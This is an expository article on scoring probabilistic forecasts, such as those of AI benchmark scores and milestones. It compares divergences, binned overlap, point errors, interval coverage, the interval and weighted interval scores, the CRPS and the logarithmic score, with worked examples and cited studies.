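Overlap is one of many ways to compare a forecast distribution with the distribution of several outcomes. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues call any such measure a *divergence* if it is never negative and is 0 for identical distributions. Total variation distance is a divergence. They extend the idea of propriety from scoring rules to divergences to decide which ones are suitable for ranking forecasts.

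Let G be the true distribution, and let Ĝ be the observed distribution of k independent outcomes drawn from it. A divergence d is *k-proper* if

E d(G, Ĝ) ≤ E d(F, Ĝ)

for every forecast F and every G, where E stands for the average over all possible sets of k outcomes. In other words, no forecast can expect to be closer to the observations than the true distribution is. A divergence is *asymptotically proper* if the inequality holds in the limit as k grows. The three-bin example shows that total variation distance is not 1-proper, and the example with five milestones shows that it is not 5-proper.

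Thorarinsdottir and colleagues prove that *score divergences* are k-proper for every k. A score divergence is defined from a proper scoring rule S as S(F, G) − S(G, G), the expected extra loss from reporting F when the true distribution is G. If we replace G with the observed distribution Ĝ, the first term becomes the forecast's average score over the k outcomes, and the second term does not depend on the forecast. A score divergence therefore ranks forecasts by their average proper score. The true distribution has the best expected score on each outcome, so it also has the best expected average. The outcomes do not have to be independent, as long as they all have the same distribution.

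The Brier score leads to the sum of the squared differences (f − g)² over the bins. The CRPS leads to the *integrated quadratic distance*, ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx.

Many popular divergences do not belong to this family, and Thorarinsdottir and colleagues give counterexamples for several of them:

- The *area metric* adds up the absolute gap between two CDFs, where the integrated quadratic distance adds up the squared gap.
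- The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance* is the largest gap between two CDFs at any threshold.
- The *Hellinger distance* compares the square roots of the bin probabilities. Its formula is √(½ Σ (√f − √g)²).

In the table, all distances are expected distances from a single outcome, and lower is better.

| Divergence | True distribution | Misreport | Distance if honest | Distance if misreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
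| Area metric | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Certainty of ½ | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Half the probability at 0, half at 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Hellinger | 25% chance of an event | 10% | 0.451 | 0.377 |

The area metric gives a better (lower) expected score for reporting certainty of ½ than for honestly reporting the uniform distribution. If the forecaster reports certainty and the outcome is y, the area between the two steps is |y − ½|, which averages 1/4. If the forecaster reports the uniform distribution, the area consists of two triangles, y²/2 and (1 − y)²/2, which average 1/6 each, or 1/3 in total. The CRPS squares the gaps, which again reverses the ranking. Its expected value is 1/6 for the honest report and 1/4 for certainty.

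Using more outcomes reduced the problem only slowly. In simulations, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues replaced the uniform distribution with k evenly spaced points, a misreport that became less extreme as k increased. The misreport still had a smaller expected area metric than the uniform distribution for every k up to 25, which suggests that the metric encourages distributions that are too narrow. For the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, a similar misreport did better than the true distribution for every k up to 5. For the Hellinger distance, reporting 10% did better than reporting the true 25% with 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10 outcomes.

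Improper measures can reward underconfidence as well as overconfidence. In the Kolmogorov-Smirnov example with one outcome, the misreport is more spread out than the truth. Another measure that Thorarinsdottir and colleagues reject divides the squared distance between two means by the forecast's variance, so forecasters can improve their expected result by exaggerating their uncertainty.

Brehmer and Gneiting's analysis of the area metric helps to explain why squaring matters. They consider a family of scores that raise the gap between the forecast CDF and the outcome's step to a power α before adding it up. With α = 1 this is the area metric for a single outcome, and with α = 2 it is the CRPS. For any power up to 1, the best report is complete certainty about the median. Powers between 1 and 2 still encourage overconfidence, while powers above 2 encourage underconfidence. For example, if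 the true probability of being below a threshold is 90%, the best report at that threshold is 98.8% for α = 1.5, 90% for α = 2 and 75% for α = 3.

The overlap calculations given here apply the definition from Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, whose paper did not test overlap. The conclusion from these calculations is at least consistent with a later remark by Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, who list the Perkins study among applied work that relies on divergences which are only asymptotically proper. They add that only score divergences have been shown to be proper for every number of outcomes.

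### The choice of bins

Overlap also depends on how one draws the bins. With bins ten points wide, the Cybench result of 82% falls in the bin from 80% to 90%, to which A gave 3.3% and B gave 7.7%. With two bins, each fifty points wide, it falls in the upper half of the scale, to which A gave 88.5% and B only 58.5%. (A score of exactly 50% would count towards the upper half.)

| Bins | Bin with the outcome | Overlap for A | Overlap for B |
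|---|---|---|---|
| Ten points wide | 80 to 90 | 0.033 | 0.077 |
| Ten points wide, moved by five | 75 to 85 | 0.086 | 0.100 |
| Twenty-five points wide | 75 to 100 | 0.097 | 0.171 |
| Three equal bins | 66.7 to 100 | 0.320 | 0.291 |
| Fifty points wide | 50 to 100 | 0.885 | 0.585 |

B ranks higher with the narrower bins and A with the wider ones. Both rankings are reasonable answers to different questions, since A was more confident that the score would be high, while B gave more probability to scores near the actual one. But someone who chooses the bins after seeing the outcome can choose which forecast ranks higher. Moving the ten-point bins by just five points multiplies A's overlap by more than two and a half.

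Any score that uses only the probability of the outcome's bin shares this weakness, including the logarithmic score of binned forecasts. The CRPS and the logarithmic score of a density need no bins, but measuring a density's overlap with observed outcomes does require them. Each outcome is a point with no width, so any finite number of outcomes shares no area with a smooth density curve, and without bins every density forecast would have an overlap of 0. One can instead smooth the observations into a density, but then the result depends on the amount of smoothing.

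With a single outcome, overlap is also local, like the logarithmic score, so it gives no credit for a near miss.

### Where overlap is useful

Overlap is still a reasonable way to describe how closely two forecasters agree. A's and B's overlap of 0.62 doesn't depend on an outcome, so there is nothing to hedge against, and the total variation distance is the most their probabilities can differ on any event. The overlap doesn't show which forecaster was closer to the truth. Overlap can also describe how far a forecast interval coincides with a measurement's margin of error.

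The case for ranking by overlap is stronger when there are many observations. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues prove that a divergence is asymptotically proper if it is bounded and if the distance between the true distribution and the observed one shrinks to 0 as observations accumulate. Total variation distance meets both conditions when the number of bins is fixed, because it never exceeds 1 and the observed frequencies approach the true probabilities.

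The triangle inequality limits how far a report can be from the truth and still have a better expected overlap than the truth. Its total variation distance from the truth can be at most twice the average distance between the truth and the observed frequencies. For true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that average is at most 0.068 with 100 independent outcomes, so the report must be less than 0.14 from the truth. With 10,000 outcomes, the limit falls to about 0.014. A climate model with a much better overlap over many thousands of days therefore probably does have the better distribution, although successive days are not independent and so carry less information than the same number of independent days.

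However, researchers often can't easily tell whether they have enough observations. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues compared 15 climate models using the hottest day of each year from 1961 to 1990, which gave them only 30 values at each place. They recommend ranking models with a divergence that is k-proper for every k, which removes the need to judge whether there are enough observations. This advice seems even more relevant to AI milestones, where there are far fewer outcomes and each has its own forecast distribution.

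Thorarinsdottir and colleagues also say that their concerns may not apply to statistical testing. A test checks whether the data would be surprising if one particular forecast were true, rather than which of several forecasts is closest to the data. For instance, if five independent milestones each have a 10% chance, the overlap between the forecast rate and the observed rate is 0.5 or less only when at least three of them happen, which has a probability of 0.9%. An overlap this low would be good evidence against the forecast, even though a report of 0% has a better expected overlap.

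### A proper version of the linear score

There is a way to keep the probability of the outcome in the score and still make honesty the best policy. Smith, Suckling and colleagues (2015), in *Towards improving the framework for probabilistic forecast evaluation*, call the linear score "naive" and set it beside a *proper linear score*, which they credit to a 1983 paper by Friedman. With lower values being better, the formula is

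−2f(y) + ∫ f(x)² dx.

The first term rewards a high density at the outcome, as before. The second term is a penalty for concentration, and it grows as the forecast becomes narrower. To see that the two are in balance, take the average over a true density g. The expected score is

∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dx − ∫ g(x)² dx,

and the forecaster can only influence the first integral, which is 0 if the report equals the truth and positive otherwise.

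With bins, the penalty is the sum of the squared probabilities, and the proper linear score equals the summed Brier score minus 1. In the three-bin example, the honest report has an expected score of −0.76 + 0.38 = −0.38. Certainty about the first bin has an expected score of −1 + 1 = 0, which is worse, so the penalty removes the whole advantage of exaggerating.

For the Cybench result, the density at 82% is 0.0054 for A and 0.0090 for B. The penalty is 0.0282 for A and 0.0128 for B, so the proper linear scores are 0.0174 for A and −0.0052 for B. Lower is better, so B is ahead, as it is with the logarithmic score.

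Smith and colleagues are not enthusiastic about this correction, because the penalty applies to narrow distributions whatever the outcome is. They also think it arguably makes the score harder to interpret, unless someone has a particular reason to care about the integral. Overlap was attractive because anyone could understand it as "the probability you gave to what happened", and the corrected score no longer has that meaning.

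The proper linear score also ignores how far the rest of the forecast was from the outcome. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues adopt a list of desirable properties for a divergence. Two of these are that the divergence between two point forecasts should equal the absolute distance between them, and that it should be in the same unit as the quantity being forecast. Overlap has neither property. They found that only the integrated quadratic distance, of the divergences available for numerical quantities, satisfied the whole list, including propriety.

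Some climate researchers have since followed this recommendation. *Evaluating temperature extremes in CMIP6 simulations using statistically proper evaluation methods* (Thorarinsdottir, Sillmann and colleagues, 2021) used the integrated quadratic distance to compare two generations of climate models on monthly temperature extremes in Europe and North America. The newer models mostly agreed better with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, but the two generations did not differ notably in their agreement with the observational dataset HadEX2.

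## What point errors and interval coverage can and cannot measure

Many forecast evaluations use point errors or interval coverage instead of scoring whole distributions. Both are easy to explain, but point errors ignore a forecaster's uncertainty, and coverage can reward uninformative intervals.

### Which best guess?

Suppose a forecaster's belief about an AI company's revenue next year is a *lognormal* distribution, which means that the logarithm of revenue follows a bell curve. The median is $16 billion and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5, so the 80% interval runs from $8.4 billion to $30.4 billion. If someone asks the forecaster for a single best guess, the right answer depends on how that person will measure the error.

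Under squared error, the best report is the mean. The expected squared error of a report x is the variance of the forecaster's belief plus (mean − x)², and the report affects only the second term. For a lognormal distribution with median m and log standard deviation s, the mean is m × exp(s²/2), or about $18.1 billion here. The mean exceeds the median because the distribution has a long tail of high revenues.

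Under absolute error, the best report is the median, $16 billion, for the same reason as in the earlier example with five milestones.

Percentage error divides the absolute error by the outcome. A miss of $4 billion counts as 50% if revenue is $8 billion, but as only 12.5% if revenue is $32 billion. Low outcomes therefore carry more weight, and a forecaster minimizes expected percentage error by reporting a value below the median. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the best report is the median of the distribution with density proportional to f(y)/y. For a lognormal belief, that median is m × exp(−s²), or about $12.5 billion.

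| Report | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12.5 billion | 125.5 | $7.6 billion | **38.3%** |
| $16.0 billion | 97.9 | **$6.9 billion** | 43.4% |
| $18.1 billion | **93.4** | $7.2 billion | 50.5% |

All three reports summarise the same belief, so someone who asks for a "best guess" and picks an error measure afterwards may reward a lucky choice of summary instead of knowledge.

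A simulation by Gneiting shows that point errors can favor a worse forecaster. Three forecasters predicted the daily value of a volatile asset 100,000 times. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the values and reported the correct mean each day. The "pessimist" always said 0.05 and the "optimist" always said 5. The pessimist had a slightly smaller average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 compared with 0.97, and a percentage error about 18 times smaller. When the error was divided by the forecast instead of by the outcome, the optimist had the smallest error. The statistician did worse than the pessimist on absolute error only because the median was less than half the mean in this example. Reporting the median would have given the statistician an average absolute error of 0.86, lower than that of either other forecaster.

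Gneiting concludes that an evaluator must either announce the error measure in advance or ask for a particular summary, such as the median, and then use a measure that suits it. This matters because percentage error is popular, with between 44% and 52% of respondents using it in three of the business surveys he collected. For AI revenue, an evaluator who wants relative errors could instead take the absolute difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome, for which the best report is again the median.

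### What a point error leaves out

Gneiting also proves that an error measure gives a proper scoring rule if it suits the summary being scored. The absolute error of a forecast's median is therefore proper, and so is the squared error of its mean. But neither is *strictly* proper, because every distribution with the same median, or the same mean, gets the same score. Forecasters can therefore misstate their uncertainty without changing their score, as long as the median or mean being scored stays the same.

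On the Cybench question, the absolute error was 20 percentage points for A and 26 for B. A third forecaster, C, might have the same median as A, 62%, but a standard deviation of 20 instead of 10. C's absolute error would also be 20, but the CRPS distinguishes between the two forecasts. With the actual result of 82%, C's CRPS would be 12.05, better than A's 14.53, because C was less certain. If the result had been 65%, A's CRPS would have been 2.69 and C's 4.85, while the absolute error would have been 3 for both.

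### Errors in days

For the date of a milestone, the natural point error is the number of days between the forecast and the event. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, used a version of this to test language models on questions from Metaculus, such as when OpenAI would announce GPT-5. They converted an error of d days to

2/(1 + exp(−αd)) − 1,

which is 0 for the exact date and approaches 1 for long misses. The constant α sets how quickly it does so. This stops a few enormous errors from dominating the average, but it also makes bad forecasts hard to tell apart. A miss twice as long as one that scores 0.96 scores 1.00 after rounding.

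The conversion can also change which date is best to report. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% probability to one month and spreads the other 60% evenly over the following twenty years. If the error is the number of days, the best date to report is the median, which is more than three years after that month. But if α is so large that any miss of more than a few months scores nearly 1, the forecaster should report the month itself.

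Yuan and colleagues also reported a CRPS for each model, to assess its confidence. Of the 13 models, 12 had a day error of at least 0.97 and a CRPS of at least 0.96. The exception, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, had 0.87 and 0.82, but on only four questions. The two measures agree closely, probably because the forecasts were so far off that their spread made little difference. All the models were small and are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

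Their CRPS also compares the forecast with a second bell curve centred on the actual date, whereas the standard CRPS uses a step at that date. The second curve is narrower if the Metaculus crowd had given the date a high density. A model that gives the exact date with the greatest possible confidence therefore gets a perfect score only if the crowd was equally confident. The expected squared gap between the forecast and the second curve is smallest when the forecast equals the average of the curves it might be compared with. That average is more spread out than the forecaster's belief, so this version encourages underconfidence.

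On questions about quantities, OLMo-2-7B had a better percentage error than its instruction-tuned version (0.02 versus 0.09) but a worse CRPS (0.62 versus 0.57). Yuan and colleagues interpret such reversals as evidence that accuracy and calibration are separate skills. However, the instruction-tuned version also had the smaller absolute error, and for all 13 models the CRPS was only 0.01 to 0.03 below the absolute error. The reversal may therefore have more to do with the difference between absolute and percentage errors than with calibration.

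### How to reach 80% coverage without knowing anything

Coverage takes a forecaster's stated uncertainty into account, but it is easy to manipulate. Suppose someone has to give 80% intervals for the future best scores on ten benchmarks, and the current best score on each is 35%. For eight benchmarks, they answer "0% to 100%", which must be right. For the other two, they answer "0% to 1%", which must be wrong, because the best score cannot fall. Their coverage is exactly 80%, although none of the intervals helps predict AI progress.

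Uninformative intervals also occur when nobody is trying to cheat. *TabReliBench* (2026), which evaluates machine-learning models for tables of data, included methods that adjust a model's intervals to bring their coverage closer to a target. Some of these methods produced infinitely wide intervals in some cases, and others produced empty ones. *TabReliBench* therefore weighs the loss of information against any improvement in coverage.

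Even when a forecaster reports intervals honestly, average coverage can look good because coverage that is too low on some questions offsets coverage that is too high on others. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested TimesFM-3, Google's model for forecasting time series, on simulated data from nine different processes. Its 80% intervals covered between 80.2% and 83.4% of outcomes on average across the processes, depending on the length of the series. But in individual scenarios the coverage ranged from 58.3% to 92.1%. Pooling questions about benchmarks with questions about revenue could hide the same kind of problem.

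Coverage is also imprecise with few questions. If ten outcomes are independent, a calibrated forecaster has a 12% chance that six or fewer of them will fall inside the 80% intervals. A forecaster whose intervals are too narrow, each with only a 60% chance of containing the outcome, still has a 17% chance that eight or more will fall inside. Outcomes for AI milestones are probably not independent, since one strong new model can raise the scores on several benchmarks at once, and this makes coverage even less reliable.

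Finally, coverage does not measure the direction or size of a forecaster's misses. The outcomes outside the intervals may all lie above them, which would suggest that the forecaster consistently underestimates progress. A miss of 7 percentage points also counts the same as a miss of 40.

### The probability integral transform

A more informative check uses the *probability integral transform* (PIT), the value of the forecast CDF at the outcome. Gneiting and colleagues recorded PIT values in their simulation with the ideal and climatological forecasters. For the Cybench result, A's PIT value is 0.977 and B's is 0.881. An outcome lies inside the central 80% interval if its PIT value is between 0.1 and 0.9, so a histogram of many PIT values shows the coverage of every central interval.

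If a forecaster is calibrated, the histogram is roughly flat. Forecasts that are too narrow produce a U shape, because too many outcomes fall in the tails. Forecasts that are too wide produce a hump in the middle. If the forecasts are consistently too low, the PIT values cluster near 1, and if they are too high, near 0. (Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe these last two patterns the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

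Point errors and interval coverage are useful for finding out why a forecaster got a bad score. A poor average CRPS could come from medians that are too low, for example, or from distributions that are too narrow, and these faults need different corrections. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen distinguish this kind of diagnosis from ranking, for which they recommend proper scores.

A PIT histogram also requires many outcomes. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulated 1,000 outcomes from normal distributions, and the fault was clearly visible in the histogram of only one of the three forecasters who had assumed the wrong type of distribution. The faults of the other two became visible with a million outcomes. In most applied settings, Bosse and colleagues advise against formally testing whether the histogram is flat, because forecasts are often correlated.

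### The interval score

An evaluator who has only intervals can still use a proper score, but it must be clear which interval the forecaster should give, since many intervals contain 80% of a distribution. Forecaster A could have given 49.2 to 74.8, or everything up to 70.4. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) reports that if an interval only has to contain a certain probability, there is in general no score for which the best reports are exactly the intervals that meet this requirement. The usual solution is to ask for the central interval, which leaves equal probability below and above it.

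Let l and u be the lower and upper ends of a central interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2. The *interval score* is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval),

where the distance is 0 if the outcome y is inside. For an 80% interval, each unit of width costs 1 point and each unit by which the interval misses the outcome costs 10.

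Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the interval they actually believe. Raising the lower end by a small amount reduces the width by that amount, but if the outcome lies below the interval, it also increases the penalty by 2/α times that amount. The reduction in width equals the expected increase in the penalty when the forecaster's probability of an outcome below the interval is α/2, which is 10% for an 80% interval. The same argument applies to the upper end.

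A's interval is 25.63 points wide and ends 7.18 points below the outcome of 82%. A's score is 25.63 + 71.84 = 97.5. B's interval contains the outcome, so its score is its width, 56.4. B scores much better, although A has the smaller absolute error and the better CRPS.

The trick with the ten questions no longer works. If all ten outcomes were 82%, each interval from 0% to 100% would score 100 and each interval from 0% to 1% would score 811. The average would be 242.

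Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, evaluated 11 language models using both coverage and a version of the interval score. They asked the models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. Because the outcomes differed greatly in magnitude, they took logarithms of the outcomes and the interval endpoints before scoring. The score stays proper because the quantiles of a variable's logarithm are the logarithms of its quantiles, but this only works for positive numbers.

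None of the models reached 90% coverage. The highest was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 79.1%. GPT-5.4 had slightly higher coverage than GPT-5.1 (75.3% against 74.6%), but GPT-5.1 had a clearly better interval score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave relatively wide intervals that still contained only 68.0% of the outcomes, which suggests that many of the intervals were in the wrong place. When the prompt asked for an interval without stating a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell to 68.2% and its score worsened from 7.32 to 11.44, which is consistent with Gneiting's advice to tell forecasters what to report.

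### From many intervals to the CRPS

The interval score is proper, but it evaluates only the two ends of one interval. The choice of interval can therefore determine who ranks higher, as the scores of A and B show.

| Central interval | Score for A | Score for B | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.5 | 74.3 | A |
| 80% | 97.5 | 56.4 | B |
| 90% | 103.9 | 72.4 | B |
| 95% | 55.2 | 86.2 | A |

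A's 95% interval ends at 81.6% and misses the outcome by less than half a percentage point, so the penalty is small compared with the extra width of B's interval.

The *weighted interval score* (WIS) combines several intervals with the median m. In the version that Bracher and colleagues recommend for K intervals, it is

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (α/2) × IS] / (K + ½),

where the sum runs over the K intervals, each with its own α. If K is large and the values of α are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the WIS is approximately the CRPS.

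The reason is that we can add up the CRPS in two directions. The original definition adds up the Brier scores at every threshold along the horizontal axis. We can instead go up the vertical axis and add up weighted distances between the outcome and each quantile of the forecast. For a threshold x below the outcome, the Brier score F(x)² equals the integral of 2τ over all levels τ from 0 to F(x). If we swap the order of integration, a quantile at level τ contributes 2τ times its distance from the outcome if it lies below the outcome, and 2(1 − τ) times that distance if it lies above. These contributions are called *quantile scores*, and their average over all levels is the CRPS. Multiplying an interval score by α/2 gives the average of the quantile scores at its two ends, which explains the weights in the WIS.

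With the nine intervals from 10% to 90%, the WIS is 15.30 for A and 16.97 for B. With 99 evenly spaced intervals, it is 14.60 for A and 16.23 for B, compared with a CRPS of 14.53 and 16.15. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected epidemic forecasts from many research groups, used the nine intervals plus a 95% and a 98% interval, which gives a WIS of 12.80 for A and 14.30 for B. The two added intervals make the levels unevenly spaced, so the WIS approximates the CRPS less closely for these forecasts, but A still ranks first. Epidemic forecasters still use these 11 intervals. For example, *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) reports the WIS computed from them, together with the score of the 80% interval.

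Bracher and colleagues applied the WIS to two models, SARIMA and KCDE, that forecast influenza one week ahead in the 2016/2017 season. SARIMA's 80% intervals covered 88% of the outcomes, and KCDE's covered all of them. SARIMA would therefore rank higher by closeness to 80% coverage, but KCDE had the better WIS, at 0.25 percentage points versus 0.35. The two models' intervals were about equally wide on average, and SARIMA scored worse because its penalties for misses were larger.

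Quantiles alone are not enough to compute the logarithmic score, because they don't determine the density between them. Bracher and colleagues think one could find a workable way to fill these gaps, but they see no justifiable way to specify the density beyond the outermost quantiles. Even if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, one outcome in fifty falls outside the 98% interval, and such outcomes can greatly affect the average logarithmic score.

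## Calculations and simulations in which proper scores disagree

The measures from the last three sections split almost evenly between A and B. The table shows how each measure ranks the two forecasts, given the actual Cybench score of 82%. Its last column shows the range of Cybench scores for which A would have ranked above B.

| Measure | A | B | Better forecast | Scores for which A does better |
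|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error of the median | 20 | 26 | A | above 59% |
| CRPS | 14.53 | 16.15 | A | 53% to 94% |
| Overlap, bins fifty points wide | 0.885 | 0.585 | A | 50% or more |
| Logarithmic score | 5.22 | 4.71 | B | 49% to 78% |
| Score of the 80% interval | 97.5 | 56.4 | B | 46% to 78% |
| 80% interval contains the outcome | no | yes | B | none |
| Overlap, bins ten points wide | 0.033 | 0.077 | B | 50% to 80% |

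The measures disagree because they depend on different parts of the forecast. Absolute error depends only on the median, and A's was six points closer to the result. Coverage depends only on the ends of the interval. A's 80% interval lies entirely inside B's, so A could not have beaten B on coverage whatever the result. The interval score also depends on the interval's width, so A would have won if the result had been inside A's interval or up to three points outside it. Overlap depends on the bin edges.

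The logarithmic score depends only on the density at 82%, where B's is 1.67 times A's. The CRPS depends on the CDF at every threshold, so it also penalizes B for giving more probability to low scores.

The two rules can also disagree in the other direction. If the result had been 51%, A would have had the better logarithmic score (3.83 against 4.04) and B the better CRPS (5.59 against 6.73). A's density is higher at 51%, but B's median is only five points away.

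### Imperfect forecasters and unlimited data

With enough questions, such disagreements disappear if one of the forecasters reports the true distribution, since that report has the best expected score under every proper rule. But Waghmare and Ziegel, citing a 2020 paper by Patton, point out that if both forecasters are wrong, proper rules can rank them differently even with infinite data. They don't find this surprising, and conclude that evaluators have to choose the rule that suits their purpose.

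*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) compares two forecasters of an outcome drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both know the mean, but one multiplies the standard deviation by some factor and the other divides it by the same factor. Du calculates their expected scores under four strictly proper rules: the logarithmic score, the CRPS, the proper linear score and the *spherical score*, which is −f(y) divided by the square root of ∫ f(x)² dx. With a factor of 2, the expected scores are as follows (lower is better).

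| Rule | True distribution | Too wide (standard deviation 2) | Too narrow (standard deviation 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 1.419 | **1.737** | 2.226 |
| CRPS | 0.564 | 0.656 | **0.610** |
| Proper linear score | −0.282 | **−0.216** | −0.149 |
| Spherical score | −0.531 | −0.475 | −0.475 |

All four rules rank the true distribution first. The wide forecast comes second under the logarithmic and proper linear scores, the narrow one comes second under the CRPS, and the two tie under the spherical score. These rankings are the same for any other factor above 1, and more data would not change them.

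The CRPS limits the penalty for a forecast that is too narrow. A forecast that puts all its probability on 0 has an expected CRPS of only 0.80, but its logarithmic score is infinite. When a forecast is too wide, its CRPS rises steadily with the width, while its logarithmic score rises only with the logarithm of the width. A forecast that is 10 times too narrow has an expected CRPS of 0.75, and one that is 10 times too wide has 2.38, but their expected logarithmic scores are 48.6 and 3.2.

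Du warns against concluding that some rules always favour wide forecasts and others narrow ones. The example treats doubling and halving the standard deviation as equally large mistakes, but which mistakes are equal depends on the rule. Doubling the standard deviation gives the same expected score as stating 0.62 times the true value under the logarithmic score, or 0.32 times under the CRPS.

If two forecasters are both calibrated and one knows everything the other knows and more, every proper scoring rule gives the better-informed one the better expected score. *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2019) relies on this result and credits it to Holzmann and Eulert. For example, the ideal forecaster from the first section has a better expected CRPS than the climatological forecaster (0.56 versus 0.80) and a better expected logarithmic score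 (1.42 versus 1.77). But two people who forecast AI milestones usually each know something that the other does not, and neither is likely to be perfectly calibrated.

A proper score can also rank a badly calibrated forecaster above a perfectly calibrated one. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, imagine two experts who each forecast rain on 1,000 days, using probabilities of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% equally often. For the first expert, it rains exactly as often as stated. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days with a forecast below 50%, and on 99% of the days with a forecast above 50%. The second expert is badly calibrated but gets a better (lower) Brier score, 0.18 compared with 0.34 when summed over both categories. The logarithmic score gives the same ranking. Nane and Cooke take this as evidence that rewarding honesty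 is different from rewarding quality. However, the ranking seems defensible, because someone deciding each day whether to carry an umbrella would probably be better off with the second expert.

### Locality or distance

Du argues for the logarithmic score because it is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Du says that locality alone does not settle which rule is better, but that it might seem unreasonable for anything else to matter.

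Du uses forecasts with two humps to show what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose that forecaster D expects a benchmark score near 25% or near 65%, depending on whether some new method works, and E expects a score near 45% or near 85%. Each hump is a bell curve with half the probability and a standard deviation of 5 points. The result is 45%, where one of E's humps is centered and D put almost no probability. E's density at the result is about 1,500 times D's, and E's logarithmic score is much better, at 3.2 compared with 10.5. But D has the better CRPS, at 8.6 compared with 10.6. A forecast's CRPS is always lowest when the outcome is at its median, however little probability there is nearby, and D's median is 45%.

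Du calls a rule *implausible* if one forecast can have r times the density of another at the outcome and still get the worse score, however large r is. The CRPS, the proper linear score and the spherical score are all implausible. For the proper linear score, Du compares a normal forecast with mean −3 and standard deviation 0.5 with one that has mean 3 and standard deviation 1. If the outcome is −5, the first forecast's mean is off by 2 and the second's by 8. The second forecast still gets the better (lower) score, 0.28 against 0.56, because both densities are close to 0 at the outcome and the narrower forecast has the larger penalty for concentration.

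Differences in the logarithmic score are also easier to interpret. With base-2 logarithms, a difference of one *bit* means that one forecaster gave the outcome twice the probability the other did. B's lead over A is 0.74 bits. Du also mentions a betting interpretation. Suppose A and B start with equal amounts of money, spread all of it over narrow ranges of possible scores in proportion to their probabilities, and get the same odds. After a result of 82%, B would have 1.67 times as much money as A. If they kept reinvesting everything, the ratios from successive questions would multiply.

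The two-humped example is a weaker objection to the CRPS if we care about distance. D placed nearly all the probability about 20 points from the result, while E placed half of it on the result and the other half 40 points away. Someone who had to prepare for a range of scores might well have been worse off with E's forecast. But the example does refute the claim that the CRPS always rewards probability near the outcome. Du traces this claim to a proof by Staël von Holstein, who used a restrictive definition of distance and himself noted that the claim fails under another definition.

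The CRPS is also easy to compute from a sample. Bracher and colleagues note that it stays finite even if a forecaster gave the outcome a probability of zero, so an occasional bad forecast does not dominate the average.

But a finite penalty may be too small. Bosse and colleagues caution in their scoringutils paper that the CRPS can be quite lenient towards extreme mispredictions. A forecaster who ruled out every Cybench score except 62% would have a CRPS of 20, only 5.5 points worse than A. That seems too lenient if a reader would have relied on the claim that no other score was possible.

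Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, while Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, according to Waghmare and Ziegel. Du recommends always including the logarithmic score, alone or with other scores. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, say that the rule should match the decision people will use the forecast to make, but that giving guidance on this is hard.

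### The scale of the question

The choice of scale can also change a ranking. Suppose a question asks what length of task AI systems will be able to complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The answer turns out to be 16 hours, and two forecasters said 8 and 30 hours. In hours, their errors are 8 and 14, so the lower forecast is better. But if progress comes in doublings, it is natural to measure the errors in doublings. They are then 1.00 and 0.91, so the higher forecast is better.

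Full distributions have the same problem. Suppose both forecasters give bell curves on the doubling scale, with medians of 8 and 30 hours and a standard deviation of one doubling each.

| Score | Median of 8 hours | Median of 30 hours |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS in hours | **4.65** | 9.46 |
| CRPS in doublings | 0.60 | **0.54** |
| Logarithmic score in hours | 3.83 | **3.74** |
| Logarithmic score in doublings | 1.42 | **1.33** |

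The CRPS ranking reverses when the scale changes, while the difference between the logarithmic scores is 0.09 on both scales. Du proves that any smooth one-to-one transformation leaves the difference between logarithmic scores unchanged. Changing the scale multiplies every forecaster's density at the outcome by the same factor, which cancels when we subtract one logarithm from another.

Du also shows a reversal with wind forecasts. Wind power is proportional to the cube of wind speed, so a forecast of one is also a forecast of the other. In Du's example, one forecaster has the better CRPS for speeds up to 11.5 if the evaluator scores the forecasts as forecasts of speed, and up to about 11.9 if the evaluator scores them as forecasts of power. Between those two speeds, the two scorings rank the forecasters differently.

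Epidemiologists face a similar choice, because case numbers can grow exponentially. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, recommend taking logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before computing the CRPS, as a complement to the usual score. The resulting score is still proper, and it measures relative rather than absolute error. It also measures how well a forecaster predicted the growth rate. If the AI systems in the example could complete 4-hour tasks a year earlier, the task length doubled twice in that year, while the forecasts of 8 and 30 hours implied 1 and 2.9 doublings.

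Scoring in hours, without taking the logarithm, penalizes forecasters less for underestimating exponential growth than for overestimating it. If the outcome is 16 hours, a forecaster who expects one doubling too few predicts 8 hours and misses by 8, while one who expects one doubling too many predicts 32 hours and misses by 16.

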